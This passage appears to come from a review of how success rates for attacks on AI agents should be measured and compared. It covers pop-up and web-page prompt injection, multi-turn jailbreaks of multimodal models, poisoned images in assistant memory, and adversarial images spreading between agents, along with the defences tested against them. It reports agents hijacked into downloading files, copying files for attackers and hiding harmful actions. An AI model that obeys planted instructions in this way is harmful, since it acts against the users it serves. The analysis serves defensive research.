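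Each agent had another 180 runs in which the pop-up's button started a download directly. These runs have no attacker's page, so they count towards compromise but not towards diversion or engagement. With a defence called SnapGuard, the screenshot agent was diverted in 76.7% of the runs with a page and engaged in none, yet its overall compromise rate was 24.3%. All of the compromises were downloads, which occurred in 73% of the download runs. SnapGuard usually raised its alarm on the attacker's page, which was early enough to stop an agent from signing in but too late to stop a download that began with the first click. Attackers who know the defence raised the overall compromise rate to 78.3%.

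Zhang and colleagues also reran pop-ups from an older test, VPI-Bench. The text of these pop-ups openly states what the agent should do. The agent that sees page elements tried to obey in 98.8% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in only 35.1%. When the researchers added warnings or examples of caution to its instructions, it still tried in 97% to 98% of runs and completed the goal in 35% to 38%.

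Nearly all of the difference comes from the length of the attacker's task. Without a defence, the agent completed 59 of 63 attacks that asked it only to upload something, but 1 of 108 that also asked it to delete or edit a file afterwards. The overall average of 35% is far from the rate for either group and depends on the mix of goals tested. A small model may be bad at editing files even when its user asks, in which case the low completion rate is a poor guide to what a stronger agent would do after the same pop-up.

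### Many steps, many chances

Long tasks also help attackers, because an agent that visits many pages gives them many chances. If each page has a 2% chance of hijacking the agent and the pages are independent, the chance of at least one hijacking in 50 pages is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. This is the usual formula for repeated attempts, but here the attempts result from the user giving the agent a long task.

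An agent's chances of obeying planted instructions on different pages aren't independent, because the same model reads every page and many attackers use similar methods. If they were independent, an agent with an average 2% chance per page would have about a 64% chance of obeying at least one instruction over 50 pages. If instead 2% of agents always obeyed a certain instruction and the rest never did, the chance over 50 pages would still be 2%. The real figure probably lies between 2% and 64%. Both figures apply only if the 2% is an average over all the pages the agent visits. If it covers only pages that carry an attack, and one page in 100 does, the chance over 50 pages is about 1%, even if pages are treated as independent.

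*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that gives some idea of how often a single attempt succeeds. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to plant instructions for agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and also give a final answer that hid it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old. Only 8 of the 41 scenarios used screenshots.

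Successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, as they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding. This is weak evidence of independence, because participants could switch scenarios, improve their attacks and reuse whatever had worked, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants chose to submit for judging.

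An attacker who can see the results and revise the attack gains more than one who only repeats it. *IterInject* (2026), a text-only study, reports successful attacks in 635 of 992 cases and attributes 616 of them to repeated refinement. Testing only the starting versions would therefore have made the agents look very robust.

### When a later step corrects an earlier one

If each of the lamp seller's five stages succeeds 80% of the time, her chance of a sale is 33%. If the agent also catches and undoes its mistake in 10% of cases after each of the first four stages, her chance falls to 21%.

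In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents recover from ordinary errors. They took successful runs, pushed the agent off course partway through, and tested whether it could restore the earlier state. Because a hidden settings file could have changed even if the screenshot matched, they also replayed the rest of the original run from the restored state and checked whether the task still succeeded.

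Agents that carried on with their task rarely recovered. Telling an agent to restore a particular earlier state, and describing that state, raised success more than tenfold. Agents can evidently undo more mistakes than they do without such instructions. Poor attempts at recovery could make things worse.

Recovery is probably harder under attack, since nobody tells the agent that anything is wrong and the attacker may control the next page it sees. Some steps can't be undone, such as submitting a password to a fake sign-in page.

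Better recovery could even help an attacker. Some attacks in *AgentHijack* failed because the agent typed into the wrong window or did things in the wrong order, and an agent that corrected these mistakes would complete the attacker's task more often. An agent can also return to the user's task without having recovered. In one successful attack, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then continued the installation the user had requested.

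### Jailbreaks built over several turns

A user can also spread a jailbreak over a conversation. Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, published in January, start with a harmless question about a picture and reach the forbidden request in the third turn. If R is the forbidden reply, made up of pieces of text r₁ to r_T, its probability is:

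P(R given Q, V, H) = P(r₁ given Q, V, H) × P(r₂ given Q, V, H, r₁) × … × P(r_T given Q, V, H and all earlier pieces)

Like any language model, a multimodal model bases its reply on its input, which here is the latest question (Q), the picture (V) and the conversation so far (H). A multi-step attack works through H, which contains the model's own earlier replies. Each time the model goes along with a mild request, its reply becomes part of the input for the next one. The last reply determines whether the attack succeeds, but the attacker also needs the model to go along with the earlier requests.

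Success rose from the second turn to the third on all five models tested. At the third turn it was 91.5% for LLaVA-7B, 82.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77.3% for GPT-4o, all now several generations old. Two models scored each reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as a success if either gave at least 4, so success was more likely than if both had to agree. The rise between turns is hard to interpret because the third question asked for the forbidden content more directly than the second. Isolating the effect of the conversation would require asking the third question on its own.

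Das and colleagues compare their attack with three single-turn attacks, which succeeded on GPT-4o in 12.3%, 19.8% and 68.6% of cases. The gap between their attack and the strongest of these is about 9 points, but they copied the 68.6% figure from that attack's original paper instead of rerunning the attack.

Text-only studies report larger gaps. In *AutoAdv* (2025), attacks succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time in one. But if five single-turn attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the conversation may well have helped, but we can't tell from these two rates alone. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that a higher multi-turn rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to change course, or a larger search budget.

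*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a fairer comparison. Each multi-turn method gets one attempt of at most five turns, and the single-turn methods get roughly the same number of calls to the model. One of the single-turn attackers can revise its prompt up to five times, but the model never sees the earlier versions. If a multi-turn attack still does better, the conversation history is a more likely reason.

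There is some evidence that the number of turns in an attack matters. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that prompts that seem harmless on their own can form an effective jailbreak in sequence. A filter that checks one message at a time could miss such an attack. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that better protection against single-turn jailbreaks doesn't guarantee protection against multi-turn ones, or the reverse, so developers have to test for both.

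### Pictures that stay in memory

Some assistants store pictures as well as text from past conversations, so an altered picture can affect later answers. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) tested this on five memory systems, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The attacker could only make small changes to pictures the user shared, for example through a compromised image host. In the paper's example, an assistant might remember a healthy meal as a fattening one and give bad dietary advice.

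In one version of the attack, the surrounding conversation described what was really in the picture. An answer counted as a success if it resembled the attacker's target, and the average success rate was 61.6%. The product formula splits this rate into two parts, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Memory system | Altered picture retrieved | Attack success | Success, as a share of retrieved |
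|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | 91.7% | 81.5% | 89% |
| UniversalRAG | 89.2% | 79.3% | 89% |
| Mem0 | 69.5% | 61.8% | 89% |
| AUGUSTUS | 54.4% | 48.3% | 89% |
| NGMemory | 41.9% | 37.2% | 89% |

The last column hardly varies, so the differences between systems come almost entirely from how often they retrieved the picture. NGMemory's low success rate is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o treated the altered picture once it was retrieved. The share of correct answers fell by only about 17 percentage points, partly because the old conversation's text often contained the right answer. This drop is a better measure of the harm to a user than the 61.6%.

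In the other version, the picture introduced a new topic, so no earlier text could contradict it, and the average success rate was 58.4%. The rates Bouzidi and colleagues report for each system are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was tested on only 16 questions, so the ranking of systems is uncertain. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, blurring the pictures before storage reduced the average success rate from 35.9% to 15.6%. Checking the pictures' captions with a language model made no difference, since a false caption can sound ordinary.

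Web agents can also store what they see, and they act on it. *MemVenom* (2026) describes an attack that plants matching text and images in an agent's memory. The attack works only if the agent stores the material, recalls it at the right moment and takes the wrong action. Once the material is stored, though, every later task that recalls it gives the attacker another chance, so the calculation for repeated exposure applies.

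### One image passed between agents

Agents that exchange pictures can spread an attack to one another. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents, all built on the early open model LLaVA-1.5. In each round, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and kept the picture. The researchers put one computed picture in a single agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents were carrying it and producing harmful text.

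Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture, β the chance that a carrier who asks a question passes it on to a non-carrier, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for instance because newer pictures push it out of a full album. Then c changes at the rate:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

If the transmission rate β is more than twice the rate γ at which agents lose the picture, the share of agents carrying it settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few carried it at the start. The factor of 2 is there because only half of the agents ask questions in any round. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, the share settles at 75%. If β is 2γ or less, the picture eventually disappears. A defence therefore doesn't have to stop every transmission, as long as agents lose the picture fast enough.

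The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. With β at 1 and γ at 0, a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than a million. The product formula still applies to any single route between two agents, and a long route is unlikely to succeed. But each carrier opens new routes, so the attack can spread even when most routes fail.

Random pairing and a million copies of one model made the spread easier than it would be among varied agents that rarely share pictures. The result mainly shows what can happen under those conditions.

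Later work has concentrated on defences. *Cowpox* (2025) explains that the picture has to make agents choose it from their albums and also make them produce the harmful text, which helps the picture spread. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) criticises defences that release a "cure" picture designed to spread even faster. Such a cure suppresses the harmful text, but agents then keep choosing the cure and their conversations become alike.

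Ma and colleagues instead have each agent simulate future conversations with several different characters. If the agent keeps choosing the same picture and giving similar replies with every character, the defence treats it as infected and searches its album for the cause. This cut the peak share of agents that had ever been infected from over 95% to below 5.5%. Their simulations had 128 agents, still mainly built on LLaVA-1.5, so there is little evidence about how current models would behave.

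Text can spread in the same way. Paul and Nandy tested six cooperating agents, and messages from one agent manipulated another in 31% of attempts. Attempts to mislead the coordinating agent succeeded 28% of the time. These rates are probably high, because for each method they reported results for the most vulnerable of three models. Signed messages, narrower permissions and other safeguards reduced success across all their attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. Paul and Nandy didn't test pictures. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated self-spreading text attacks in a copy of a real agent system. However, it notes that real channels carry many other messages, which make the planted one less prominent, and that many operators restrict what their agents can do.

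### Which figures can be compared

Success rates are comparable only if they refer to the same point in the attack. The phone tests by Guo and colleagues required only one wrong action, so their 23% to 30% is not comparable to the 20.3% in *AgentHijack*. The nearest counterpart in *AgentHijack* is the 47.0% of cases in which the software accepted the attacker's action, and even that comparison is loose because the attackers differed so much in what they knew.

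Attack success rates must also count the same unit to be comparable. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study of pop-ups reported the share of steps in which an agent clicked a pop-up, while they report the share of runs. An agent that clicks one pop-up in each ten-step run scores 10% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

Comparisons within one study are much safer. If the models, tasks and final test stay the same, a fall from 24% to 4% is good evidence that a defence helped, even if neither figure would hold elsewhere. Rates for a single stage are also comparable between systems if each rate covers only the cases that reached that stage. Compared this way, the memory results show a difference in retrieval but none in what followed.

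Researchers reporting a multi-step attack should give how many cases entered and passed each stage, and state whether they measured all the stages in the same runs. They should also state where the attack began, since a test that starts the agent on the attacker's page skips a stage at which a real attack might fail. They should give the number of attempts and turns, and state whether the attacker could see the results and revise the attack. The final test should check the state of the computer, the account or the room, and researchers should apply the same check to runs without an attack. If an agent corrected itself, they should state whether it did so before or after the harm.
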